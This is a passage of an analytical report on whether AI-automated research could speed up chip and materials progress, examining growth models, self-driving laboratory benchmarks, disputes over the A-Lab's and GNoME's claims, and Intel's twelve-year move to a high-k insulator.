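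The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. But ideas that work in small models may fail in large ones, so a company needs more compute for a realistic test as its best model grows. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace these experiments at all.

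Both estimates reflect the same fall in wages' share of companies' research costs. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent relatively more on it, as they would if it were a good substitute for people. But the price of large-scale experiments had risen even faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, so they probably couldn't do without them.

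We can't tell from the data which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute. They took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of large-scale experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the excellent fit is not very reassuring. The first estimate treats raw compute as the right unit, but if that were correct, σ should have stayed the same when they added the scale of training to the calculation, and it changed.

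Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below one and research compute stays fixed, AI software can improve explosively only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have set off the explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu reasonably consider implausible.

However, this result assumes that better software doesn't reduce the resources each experiment needs. If a company tested its ideas on models of a fixed ability, better algorithms would let it run more tests on the same chips, so chips would limit its research less as software improved. Better software can do less to speed up experiments in a materials laboratory. It might reduce the number of samples the laboratory needs, but it wouldn't shorten the time each sample must be heated, which can be a day.

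### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

As the last section mentioned, Davidson and colleagues reply that AI could offset the bottlenecks by taking over new tasks fast enough.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) works out how fast is fast enough for research on AI software, with the number of chips and human researchers held fixed. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

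Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited. The human researchers all move to the remaining tenth, so each remaining task gets ten times as many people. If tasks can't replace one another at all, research becomes ten times faster and then stops speeding up. In general, research effort can't exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where L is now the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling in the example is a hundred times the original level. Every time the human share halves, the ceiling doubles if σ is zero and quadruples if σ is 0.5. Growth can keep accelerating only if this ceiling rises faster than ideas get harder to find.

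Efficiency also has to improve fast enough. If AI can do more tasks but the company has the same chips and no better software to run on them, it has to divide the same AI workforce among more tasks.

Tadepalli expresses both requirements as returns to cumulative research effort. Each time that effort doubles, the ceiling on research and the effective supply of AI labour must each more than double. The central estimates are 3.45 doublings for the ceiling (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for AI labour (range 0.45 to 2.52). Both requirements held in 49 per cent of simulations, but Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion.

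The estimate for capability uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's 96 tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributes slightly under half of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute.

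These numbers support Davidson and colleagues' reply more than one might expect. Even with σ at zero, the central estimate for capability would be about 1.35, still above the threshold. Knowing σ exactly would remove only 2 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent. If the model is right, weak links among the thinking tasks of software research may stop limiting progress fairly quickly.

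I would not carry that conclusion over to chips and materials.

The ceiling in Tadepalli's model rises because people can move from automated tasks to the ones that remain. When AI takes over chip design, the designers can move to other tasks, but they can't substitute for furnaces or wafer lines. METR's long tasks take a person many hours of work, while a reliability test takes a long time because the metal has to age. An AI that can handle a year-long project therefore doesn't shorten a year-long test. Even for software, Tadepalli leaves out the compute that experiments use and says that it could be a bottleneck.

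Physical bottlenecks would limit the gains from automation unless AI replaced tests with simulations that engineers trust, or helped to build equipment about as fast as the supply of ideas grows.

### How much research can go on at once

Adding equipment along with researchers doesn't remove every limit. Doubling all of a factory's inputs can double its output, since the owner can build a second factory, but doubling all the inputs to research might produce the same discovery twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that growth models have missed the importance of this limit.

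The usual models allow for some duplicated work. They might assume that a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times faster. But a million times as many would then make it a thousand times faster, so with enough researchers progress could reach any speed. Trammell finds this implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to cut the cost of making robots at a factory. However many of today's engineers joined the team, they couldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

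In his model, effective research input equals the scarcer of the raw inputs and the "parallelization technology" that people use to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples of this technology include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

Growth after automation depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, the usual models are right. If it falls behind that supply but still improves faster than technology in general, growth explodes more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

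Suppose the number of AI researchers doubles every six months, while the number that can usefully work together doubles every year. If the two numbers start equal, after five years there are 1,024 times as many researchers but useful work for only 32 times as many.

Those doubling times are invented, and Trammell offers no real ones. He says the parameter has barely been studied. He also thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually been the tighter limit. If so, historical estimates such as the β of 0.2 for chips come from a period when research mostly did not reach the limit on parallel work, so they are little help in locating that limit.

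Other work gives reasons to expect such a limit but does not locate it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, under which the communication burden grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a thousand form 499,500. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, built two mathematical models in which researchers either produce new knowledge or absorb what others have found. In these models, knowledge advanced faster in larger communities, but with diminishing returns, and researchers did better to spend more of their time absorbing as the community grew. *Academia x Industry* (2026) warns that parallel chip research projects risk rediscovering the same innovations.

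AI researchers might escape some of this. Trammell points out that copies of one model can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. He expects a one-time, possibly large increase in how many can work together. Individual AI systems could also become smarter, which would help without adding more researchers. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied.

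Some stages of materials science suit parallel work very well. According to *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2007), it is worth backing more approaches when the potential benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to work. Simple probability shows why the likelihood of success matters. If each alloy has a 50 per cent chance of success, trying a fifth one raises the chance that at least one works by only 3 percentage points. If each has a 5 per cent chance, the fifth adds 4 points, nearly as much as the first did. A search through thousands of unlikely alloys can therefore use a lot of robots, provided the alloys don't all fail for the same reason, as they might if one AI model proposed them all.

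Scherer also found that mixing parallel and successive trials is more profitable, but going beyond two successive rounds adds little. This helps a laboratory with plenty of robots somewhat, since it may not need a long series of rounds. It helps much less once the chipmaker has chosen an alloy and has to get one process working, because each wafer run then depends on what went wrong in the last.

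Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. At some point, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Researchers could then improve the coordination tools and see how far that point moves. A self-driving laboratory could run a similar trial with robots, although it would cost more.

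### Reading prices, queues and idle machines

Few assessors can run such experiments, so they usually have to infer the bottleneck from what they can observe.

A rising price is an obvious but imperfect sign of which input limits the loop. If wafers are the limit, buyers should bid up their price. But a price can also be high because one seller dominates the market, as Whitfill and Wu note of Nvidia, and it can stay low during a severe shortage if buyers signed contracts years earlier. Many scarce inputs have no price, such as the time of the one technician who understands a particular machine. In Whitfill and Wu's data, a calculation became much cheaper while a large-scale experiment became more expensive, so the same chips can look abundant or scarce depending on which of the two an assessor counts.

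Queues reveal shortages that don't show up in prices. They also exaggerate them, because worried customers order from several suppliers and later cancel, and because people queue readily for anything that is free. Even without this inflated demand, a queue is hard to interpret. In a standard model where jobs arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait for a machine that is busy 80 per cent of the time is four times the length of an average job. At 90 per cent it is nine times, and at 95 per cent it is nineteen times. About 6 per cent more capacity would more than halve that last wait. A long queue may therefore need only a small increase in capacity, and its length is a poor guide to how much more the loop would produce without it.

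Idle equipment suggests that something else limits the loop. If a furnace stands empty half the week, the laboratory probably lacks ideas, raw materials or people, although some firms keep spare machines in case of breakdowns or sudden orders. Busy equipment isn't necessarily the limit either. An AI that proposes endless mediocre alloys will keep every furnace running, so the laboratory will seem to need more furnaces even though the real shortage is of good ideas.

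A safer test for the limiting input is to add a little of one input and see whether finished output rises. For example, if AI proposes 100 samples a week, the furnace can make 40 and the microscope can examine 25, the microscope is the bottleneck, even though proposals pile up at the furnace. A second furnace would only produce more unexamined samples, while a second microscope would raise the number of results from 25 to 40 a week. The furnace would then be the bottleneck.

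This test works best when the effect on output appears quickly. The laboratory would see the effect of a second microscope within a week, but a chipmaker might wait years to learn whether the extra results had improved a chip.

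## Measuring how much automated laboratories speed up materials science

Materials research is the easiest physical link in the loop to measure, because a laboratory can finish many experiments in minutes or days. Much of the evidence comes from self-driving laboratories, with reported speed-ups ranging from 1.3 to 100 times. Much of that range comes from differences in what each team counted and what it compared its laboratory with.

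### How the laboratory picks an experiment

Ada, a robotic laboratory that makes thin films, is a typical example. The goal was to help positive charge move through spiro-OMeTAD, a material common in solar cells made from perovskites, a family of crystals, many of which absorb or emit light well. *Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions* lists the steps. Robots mix an ink, spin it into a film and heat it. They photograph the film, then measure how it absorbs light and how well it conducts electricity. Software combines the measurements into one score and chooses the next recipe, and the robots start again.

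To choose well, the software needs a model that predicts the score of every untried recipe and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. Its uncertainty is small near recipes the laboratory has already tried and large elsewhere. The software then applies a selection rule to choose the recipe most worth making. This combination of model and rule is called Bayesian optimisation.

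Suppose the best film so far scores 70, and there are three untried recipes (all figures invented):

| Recipe | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 70 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 2 | 84% | 2.17 |
| B | 66 | 12 | 37% | 3.05 |
| C | 60 | 5 | 2% | 0.04 |

The last column comes from a popular rule, which averages the possible gains over the current best and counts every disappointing result as a gain of zero. For a prediction μ with standard deviation σ and a current best of b, it is

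EI = (μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. For recipe B, z is −4/12, so the expected improvement is −4 × 0.369 + 12 × 0.377 = 3.05.

The laboratory makes B, even though B will probably be worse than the film it already has. Recipe A would almost certainly bring a small gain, while B has a decent chance of a large one. If B scores only 58, the model's predictions for similar recipes drop, and the uncertainty of those predictions falls. The laboratory will then probably make A next.

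### Experiments per day, and experiments per target

A laboratory can speed up research by running more experiments each day or by needing fewer of them. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, call the second kind of gain the acceleration factor:

AF = (experiments the baseline needs to reach a target) / (experiments the laboratory needs to reach it).

The usual baseline is random choice, partly because its performance is easy to predict. If F(y) is the fraction of all possible recipes that score no better than y, the median best score after n random experiments is the y for which F(y)^n = 1/2. A laboratory must try about 69 recipes at random to have an even chance of finding one in the top 1 per cent, because 0.99^69 is about 1/2. With an acceleration factor of 6, it would need to try about 12.

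The time to reach a target is the number of experiments needed divided by the number run per day, so a gain in throughput multiplies with a reduction in experiments needed. A robot that runs ten times as many experiments a day as a person and needs a sixth as many would reach the target 60 times faster. The two figures can be multiplied only if they use the same baseline and the same target, which they rarely do.

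Choosing experiments cleverly also helps less when a laboratory can try nearly everything. Adesiji and colleagues compared the best result from this approach with the best result from random search after the same number of experiments. The advantage over random search peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable variable, then shrinks as random search gradually catches up.

### What the median of six means

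Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, but only about 40 per cent of them measured performance against any baseline. They list 33 acceleration factors, ranging from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. The factor tends to be higher when there are more variables to adjust, because random search covers a large space poorly.

Only seven of the 33 come from two sets of physical experiments, one for the algorithm and one for the baseline. Another 19 replay old data. The algorithm chooses an experiment, and the researchers look up the result in a table of completed experiments. The remaining seven use computer models of a material. Replays require no new experiments and are useful for comparing algorithms, but the algorithm can only choose from recipes in the table, and replays leave out equipment failures such as jams.

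The review concludes that self-driving laboratories are on average six times faster than random sampling, but only 19 of the 33 comparisons in its table use random sampling as the baseline. The other 14 use baselines such as a regular grid of recipes, another algorithm or people. The median speedup for the 19 is 5, so the error makes little difference.

The choice of target matters more. The seven physical comparisons have a median factor of 18, which is higher than 6, but two of the seven come from one project on the toughness of barrel-shaped structures. That project's factor is 18 or 56 depending on which level of performance the researchers take as the target, even though the robot, the structures and the baseline are the same.

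For the feedback loop, the relevant baseline is a competent researcher, but only two of the 33 factors use people as the baseline, and both are 1.3. In one, experts took 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, and Bayesian optimisation took ten. The gain was small, but the problem had only one variable, so it was about as easy for a person as such a problem can be.

The other 1.3 compares people with random search on the problem of finding a liquid that conducts ions well. Surprisingly, people needed 1.3 times as many experiments as random search. Bayesian optimisation needed a sixth as many as random search on the same problem. If both comparisons used the same target, Bayesian optimisation needed about an eighth as many experiments as people did (1.3 × 6 = 7.8).

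Adesiji and colleagues also describe a contest using recorded data in which 50 expert chemists and an algorithm tried to raise the yield of a reaction with ten variables. Over the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher. By the fifteenth, the algorithm was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. The chemists presumably led early because of their knowledge of chemistry, which the algorithm had to infer from results.

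Language models might supply some of that knowledge. AZoM's *Autonomous System Creates Tailored Polymers Using Inverse Design* reports that researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and two universities used language models to extract data on polymers from published papers, including from tables and images. A second model then predicted which building blocks would give a desired property, and Argonne's robotic laboratory, Polybot, made and tested the polymers. This is a sensible way to reduce the number of early, uninformed experiments. The team reports needing far fewer experiments, but we can't use a claim like that in a calculation without a count and a baseline.

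### What laboratories achieved in 2026

PoLARIS is one of the more impressive recent systems, judged by experiments per day. Researchers at North Carolina State and Brown universities presented it in *Nature Communications* in May 2026. It makes nanoplatelets, light-emitting crystals a few billionths of a metre thick, without lead or other toxic heavy metals. Each experiment takes place in a tiny droplet that flows through a heated reactor. NC State reports that after people chose the starting chemicals and the goal, PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and found brighter nanoplatelets.

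The published comparison with human researchers is much looser. NC State University contrasts PoLARIS with traditional research that "can take years to discover a handful of promising materials". But the 12 hours cover only one search with the ingredients already chosen, rather than a whole programme of discovery. Perovskite-Info's *AI-driven microfluidic platform accelerates discovery of bright lead-free perovskite nanoplatelets* adds that there are billions of possible recipes, but this doesn't show how many a chemist would have needed to try.

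Another system from the same university, Flex-Cat, searches for catalysts and the conditions in which they work best. Technology Networks' *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* reports 680 experiments with 16 ligands, molecules that tune how the catalyst behaves. Catalyst activity rose more than 2.5-fold, which measures how much the catalyst improved, not how much faster the research went. Calculating an acceleration factor would require knowing how many experiments chemists needed for the same improvement.

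Qumus, a robotic laboratory built mainly at Princeton, is closer to chipmaking. Language models plan its work and direct its machines. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *Qumus*) asked it to make a transistor from graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Qumus peeled flakes of an insulating crystal off a larger piece with sticky tape, chose suitable flakes, designed the layout and stacked the insulator and graphene on metal electrodes. This took about 90 minutes and 30 steps, without human intervention.

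The 90 minutes do not include the time needed to obtain suitable graphene flakes, which were already in stock, or to make the electrodes. People had made those beforehand, using an electron beam to draw the pattern, then etching the surface and depositing the metal. Shi and colleagues also present microscope images of the finished transistor without reporting an electrical test, so their demonstration shows that the transistor was assembled but does not show that it works. It is still a considerable achievement in robotics. When somebody removed a chip during another experiment, Qumus detected that it was missing and made a new one.

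In a separate trial, Qumus had to make a graphene flake larger than 200 square micrometres with no record of earlier experiments. It adjusted four settings, including temperature and peeling speed. It came close on the first attempt and succeeded on the fifth, after more than four hours. Shi and colleagues suggest that the language model's training data probably included relevant knowledge, which fits the idea that language models can give a search a better start.

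Automation can also improve reproducibility, which neither measure of speed captures. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous closed-loop framework for reproducible perovskite solar cells* that their system made cells with nearly five times the reproducibility of manual work. If that means the random variation between cells was a fifth as large, researchers would need only about one twenty-fifth as many repeats to detect the same small improvement, because the number of repeats is proportional to the square of the variation. For a process intended for factory use, better reproducibility could be worth more than a faster search.

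The number of automated laboratories is growing. Nanowerk (2025) reported that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had demonstrated AutoBot, a robot that makes and tests perovskite films. *Automated Lab Speeds Up Material Development* describes a new platform at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology for investigating thousands of variants of materials for solar cells and other light-related devices. *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (Attwood, 2026) covers another at the University of Nottingham. Companies are building them too. Periodic Labs raised $300 million in 2025, and one of its founders, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, had worked on both of the projects discussed next. These laboratories add physical throughput, but their opening doesn't show how much they speed up materials science.

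### Predicted, made, new and useful

In November 2023, Google DeepMind published results from GNoME, an AI system that predicts which crystals are stable, meaning they would not break down into other known compounds. GNoME produced 2.2 million candidate structures, of which DeepMind listed about 380,000 as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures, which is decent evidence that the predictions had some validity.

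A paper on the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, appeared in the same journal on the same day. *How to accelerate the inorganic materials synthesis* describes how the lab combined calculations, recipes from the scientific literature and machine learning to plan its robots' work and interpret the results. The lab's creators reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

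Researchers soon objected to the claims made for GNoME and the A-Lab. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's list contained compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They argued that about two thirds of its claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms are mixed more randomly than predicted. Such compounds are easy to mistake for the predicted ones when the main evidence is X-ray diffraction, which identifies a crystal by how it scatters X-rays.

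Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues have since corrected their A-Lab paper. In *Author Correction*, they acknowledge that readers could misinterpret the claims of novelty, and explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After checking the diffraction patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the other 40 successes and found four inconclusive.

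The A-Lab's revised success rate is 36 out of 57 (63 per cent), down from 41 out of 58 (71 per cent), which is still good for a robot working from predictions. On the original figures, it discovered 2.4 new materials a day. If its critics are right, it discovered none, despite running the same number of experiments per day. Even a new compound has no effect on chips unless it does something a chipmaker needs.

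### The 44 per cent that should not be in the calculation

An assessor could avoid much of this trouble by directly measuring how many more useful materials researchers find when they have AI. For a few months, a paper released in late 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, seemed to provide such a measurement. The paper, which covered 1,018 scientists at a large American firm, reported that the firm had introduced an AI tool to different teams at random times, and that scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more product prototypes.

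The paper seemed nearly ideal evidence for anyone studying the loop, because it described following materials from discovery to product inside a real company. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public circulation. MIT didn't publish the details, citing student privacy.

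The claim that AI-assisted researchers find 44 per cent more materials comes from this paper. News stories and slides that repeat the figure in 2026 add no evidence unless they draw on different data. Forecasts should leave out the 44 per cent, along with the paper's figures for patents and products. They shouldn't replace it with zero, because MIT's announcement leaves the effect unmeasured, and AI might help such researchers by more than 44 per cent or by much less.

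### How a factor of 120 becomes 1.5

Combining sound figures carelessly can produce a bad estimate. Suppose a chemist runs six experiments a day and a self-driving laboratory runs one campaign of 120 a day, the number PoLARIS completed in 12 hours. The laboratory then runs experiments 20 times faster than the chemist. An assessor would be wrong to multiply that by the median acceleration factor of 6 and conclude that materials research has become 120 times faster.

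The figure of 6 mostly measures an advantage over random choice, but the chemist doesn't choose at random. Suppose the search is fairly simple, and the chemist needs 1.3 times as many experiments as the algorithm. Suppose also that either search takes four days to set up, and that the best material must then pass an ageing test. Gao and colleagues ran their solar cells for 1,200 hours, or 50 days.

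| | Chemist | Self-driving laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments needed | 156 | 120 |
| Days of experiments | 26 | 1 |
| Days of setting up | 4 | 4 |
| Days of ageing | 50 | 50 |
| Total days | 80 | 55 |

The search is 26 times faster, but the whole project is only about 1.5 times faster. The figures for the chemist are invented, and the project's speedup would be larger for a harder search. If the chemist needed eight times as many experiments as the algorithm, the project would take 214 days by hand and still 55 with the robot, so it would be 3.9 times faster.

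The laboratory could also age dozens of its best recipes side by side and end up with a better material than the chemist's. The assessor should measure that improvement separately instead of counting it as extra speed.

The best-known current claim about the A-Lab has a similar problem. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the lab now runs experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Running around the clock gives it 168 hours a week to a person's 40, which accounts for a factor of 4.2. The remaining factor of 24 presumably comes mostly from handling many samples at once, because a robot can't make a powder react faster in the oven. The claim is about experiments per day, so it doesn't show that the lab finds 100 times as many useful materials.

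### What holds the laboratories back now

Shi and colleagues report that Qumus is limited mainly by its instruments, not its algorithms. It spends most of its time moving parts, focusing the microscope and waiting for samples to reach the right temperature. Faster hardware could considerably shorten the first two steps, but the wait depends partly on how quickly heat spreads through the sample.

Preparing liquid samples is easy to automate, but preparing solid metal ones is much harder. A team at Tohoku University has built a platform that heats metal specimens, examines them with X-rays and tests their strength. ACN Newswire's *Automated platform accelerates research on metallic materials* (2026) reports that the robotic handling takes about 13 minutes per specimen, not counting the heat treatment. If the heat treatment takes two hours, eliminating the handling would save only about a tenth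 of the total time. The platform's results agreed with manual measurements, but the AI doesn't yet choose the next heat treatment, so the system is not a complete self-driving laboratory.

Slow measurements are a harder problem. Tests of how solar-cell films age generally take hundreds or thousands of hours, and running many at once doesn't produce results any sooner. During the 50 days of Gao and colleagues' ageing test, PoLARIS could run 12,000 experiments at its fastest rate. Fast measurements, in turn, can be inconclusive. X-ray diffraction made the A-Lab's original work quick, but it was not enough on its own for the four doubtful compounds.

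Automated laboratories still need a lot of human work. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at the A-Lab, the robots often can't recover by themselves. Sisson describes graduate students who get an alert at night, check the cameras and try to fix the problem from bed. If a laboratory stops for eight hours a night because nobody responds, it loses a third of its output, however good its AI is.

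Cost is harder to judge because laboratories report experiments per day much more often than cost per confirmed material. It probably varies a lot. Qumus peels its flakes with a device based on the arm of a 3D printer, while the A-Lab uses industrial ovens and a national laboratory's computing resources. A cheap design would matter more for the feedback loop than a slightly faster one, since other laboratories could copy it.

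The supply of ideas from algorithms has grown faster than laboratories' capacity to test them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* discusses an August 2026 essay in *Science* about this gap by Milad Abolhasani, one of the researchers behind PoLARIS and Flex-Cat. He suggests connecting laboratories so that they can use one another's results and repeat fewer experiments. That would get more out of existing equipment.

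Scientists also still choose what to study. In PoLARIS they chose the ingredients and the property to improve, and at the A-Lab they decide what to investigate next. These choices may not limit the number of experiments, but they strongly affect how valuable the experiments are. For example, a laboratory could search efficiently for brighter nanoplatelets without helping anyone make a better chip.

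An acceleration factor doesn't measure how much these laboratories would gain from better AI, which we also need to know to judge the feedback loop. Much of the gain in the 2025 review comes from Bayesian optimisation, which often runs on an ordinary computer. A laboratory that adopts it may improve sixfold over random search once, but more AI chips won't give it another sixfold improvement. Shi and colleagues tried Qumus with six leading language models, and it produced a graphene flake with each one. On a task like that, a better model would add little until somebody built faster hardware. Better AI might still help a great deal with harder tasks, such as deciding which materials are worth making.

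## Getting a new material or process into chip production

An automated laboratory's task ends with a good sample. Turning that sample into a working step in a fab has historically taken years, and AI has so far sped up only some of that work.

### From a sample to a production line

Engineers first look for a way to deposit the material as a thin film. They build simple test devices from it, then transistors, and then try to fit the film into a production process with hundreds of other steps. The film has to survive the heat and harsh chemicals of the later steps. It can also contaminate the fab's machines, which trial wafers often share with wafers made for sale, and stray atoms of some metals ruin transistors.

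Test chips come next. Engineers work out why some of them fail and remove the causes one by one, a process called yield learning (yield is the share of chips that work). Other engineers age the chips to see how long they last. Finally, customers try the chips in their own products before ordering in volume.

Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking machines, put the cost of one experiment on a real wafer at more than $1,000, including machine time and electron microscopy (*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, 2023). Companies seldom publish the costs of later stages, but their dates are easier to find.

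### Twelve years to replace an insulator

The best-documented case is the insulator inside Intel's transistors. A transistor's gate is an electrode that switches the current on and off, and a thin insulating layer separates it from the silicon channel below. For decades that layer was silicon dioxide, and chipmakers thinned it with each generation. By 2003 it was 1.2 nanometres thick, or about five atoms, and electrons were leaking through it. Four Intel engineers describe the case in *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007).

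Intel needed a material with a higher dielectric constant, k, which measures how strongly a material concentrates an electric field. The charge that a given gate voltage draws into the channel is proportional to k/t, where t is the insulator's thickness. If k is six times higher, the insulator can be six times thicker without weakening the gate's control of the channel, and far fewer electrons leak through. Physics Today's *semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors* reports an expert's guess that the new insulator was a derivative of hafnium oxide, with a k six to eight times that of silicon dioxide.

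| Milestone | Date | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a new insulator begins | Mid-1990s | |
| Working transistors with the new insulator and metal gates | Mid-2003 | About 8 years |
| Intel commits its next generation of processors | Late 2004 | Nearly 1.5 years |
| Working memory chip with over a billion transistors | January 2006 | Just over 1 year |
| Working processors | January 2007 | 1 year |
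| Volume production | Second half of 2007 | Under 1 year |

That makes about twelve years. (A timeline in the same article starts the search in the late 1990s, which would make it nine or ten.)

Intel had less trouble finding candidate materials than making them work. Its early list included hafnium dioxide, along with other oxides and silicates. For the first two years every candidate worked poorly, because electric charge got stuck in the test devices. The way the engineers deposited the films was leaving tiny gaps and pockets. The problem largely went away when they switched to atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time.

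The first transistors with the new insulator needed too much voltage and switched too slowly, because the insulator worked badly with a silicon gate. Simulations suggested that a metal gate would help, and experiments confirmed it. Chips use two complementary types of transistor, so Intel needed two metals. Both also had to withstand a very hot step later in the process. Intel eventually made the gate after the hot step instead, which many of its rivals considered too big a change to the process.

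If an AI had suggested hafnium dioxide to Intel in 1995, it would have named a material the company's engineers were going to try anyway. Advice about atomic layer deposition or metal gates might have saved them years. This is a reason to be wary of using the number of predicted materials, such as GNoME's 380,000 crystals, to estimate how much sooner chips will improve.

Intel announced in November 2003 that it had identified the right insulator and gate metals (Intel, 2003), but volume production was still four years away. It had built its transistors with an older, larger process and hadn't yet put both types of transistor on one wafer. After the billion-transistor memory chip worked, the team still had to raise performance, reliability and yield to the level processors need.

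If AI had made everything before mid-2003 instantaneous, the whole programme would have been only about three times faster, because the remaining work took about four years. Intel also introduced a new chip generation only roughly every two years, and it had to make a change this fundamental at the start of one. A material that just misses a generation may wait two years for the next, so saving a few months in the laboratory could bring production forward by two years or not at all.

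### Why 94 per cent is a long way from a chip

Some of today's candidates are 2D materials, sheets no more than a few atoms thick. Transistors made from them have recently moved from hand-made samples to production equipment. James (2026), in *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling*, reports that TSMC, ASML and the Belgian research institute imec used standard production tools to make such transistors on a 300-millimetre wafer, the size that advanced fabs use, and that 94 per cent of the devices worked. This is much closer to manufacturing than the method used by Qumus, the robot that peeled its flakes off with sticky tape.

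A new material or process must produce transistors that almost never fail before it can be used in a commercial chip. If each transistor has a 94 per cent chance of working, a circuit of 100 transistors works 0.2 per cent of the time. A chip with a billion transistors would work about 37 per cent of the time if each had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, ignoring the spare parts that designers include to replace faulty ones. Early yields usually improve a lot, but the remaining faults get rarer and harder to find. To be 95 per cent sure that fewer than one device in a million fails, engineers must test about three million without a single failure. Intel's choice of a memory chip as its first full test therefore makes sense, because a memory chip packs a huge number of nearly identical transistors into a regular grid.

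Photoresists, the light-sensitive films that take up the printed pattern, are further along. Lam Research sells a dry resist, which its machines deposit from vapour instead of spreading as a liquid. The company's *Coming Soon to a Computer Near You* claims that this resist plays a key role in the newest "2 nm" chips. In March, Lam and IBM began a five-year agreement to develop new materials and use the resist with High-NA EUV, ASML's latest printing machines (Lam Research, 2026). They plan to build and validate full process flows, because a resist that prints a sharp pattern is useful only if later steps can transfer that pattern into a working layer.

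### Engineers against algorithms

Engineers spend much of the time between a promising film and a product finding the right machine settings, which they call a recipe. Kanarik and colleagues turned this search into a game to compare people with algorithms. The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide with plasma, an electrically charged gas. Players chose 11 settings, such as pressure, gas flows and temperature, and a simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch cost another $1,000. A recipe chosen at random had a 0.003 per cent chance of meeting the target.

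The best of three senior engineers reached the target for $105,000. Junior engineers spent about twice as much as senior ones for the same progress. The team then ran three versions of Bayesian optimisation 100 times each with no prior knowledge, and only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. The team let one unsuccessful attempt continue, and it finished at $739,000.

The combination did much better. The engineer made the early choices and narrowed the range of settings, then handed all the results to an algorithm. With the best algorithm and the best handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000. Handing over earlier gave the algorithm too little guidance, while handing over later meant paying the engineer for fine-tuning that the algorithm did more cheaply. The engineer's narrower range alone raised the chance that a random recipe would work 90-fold, from 0.003 to 0.27 per cent.

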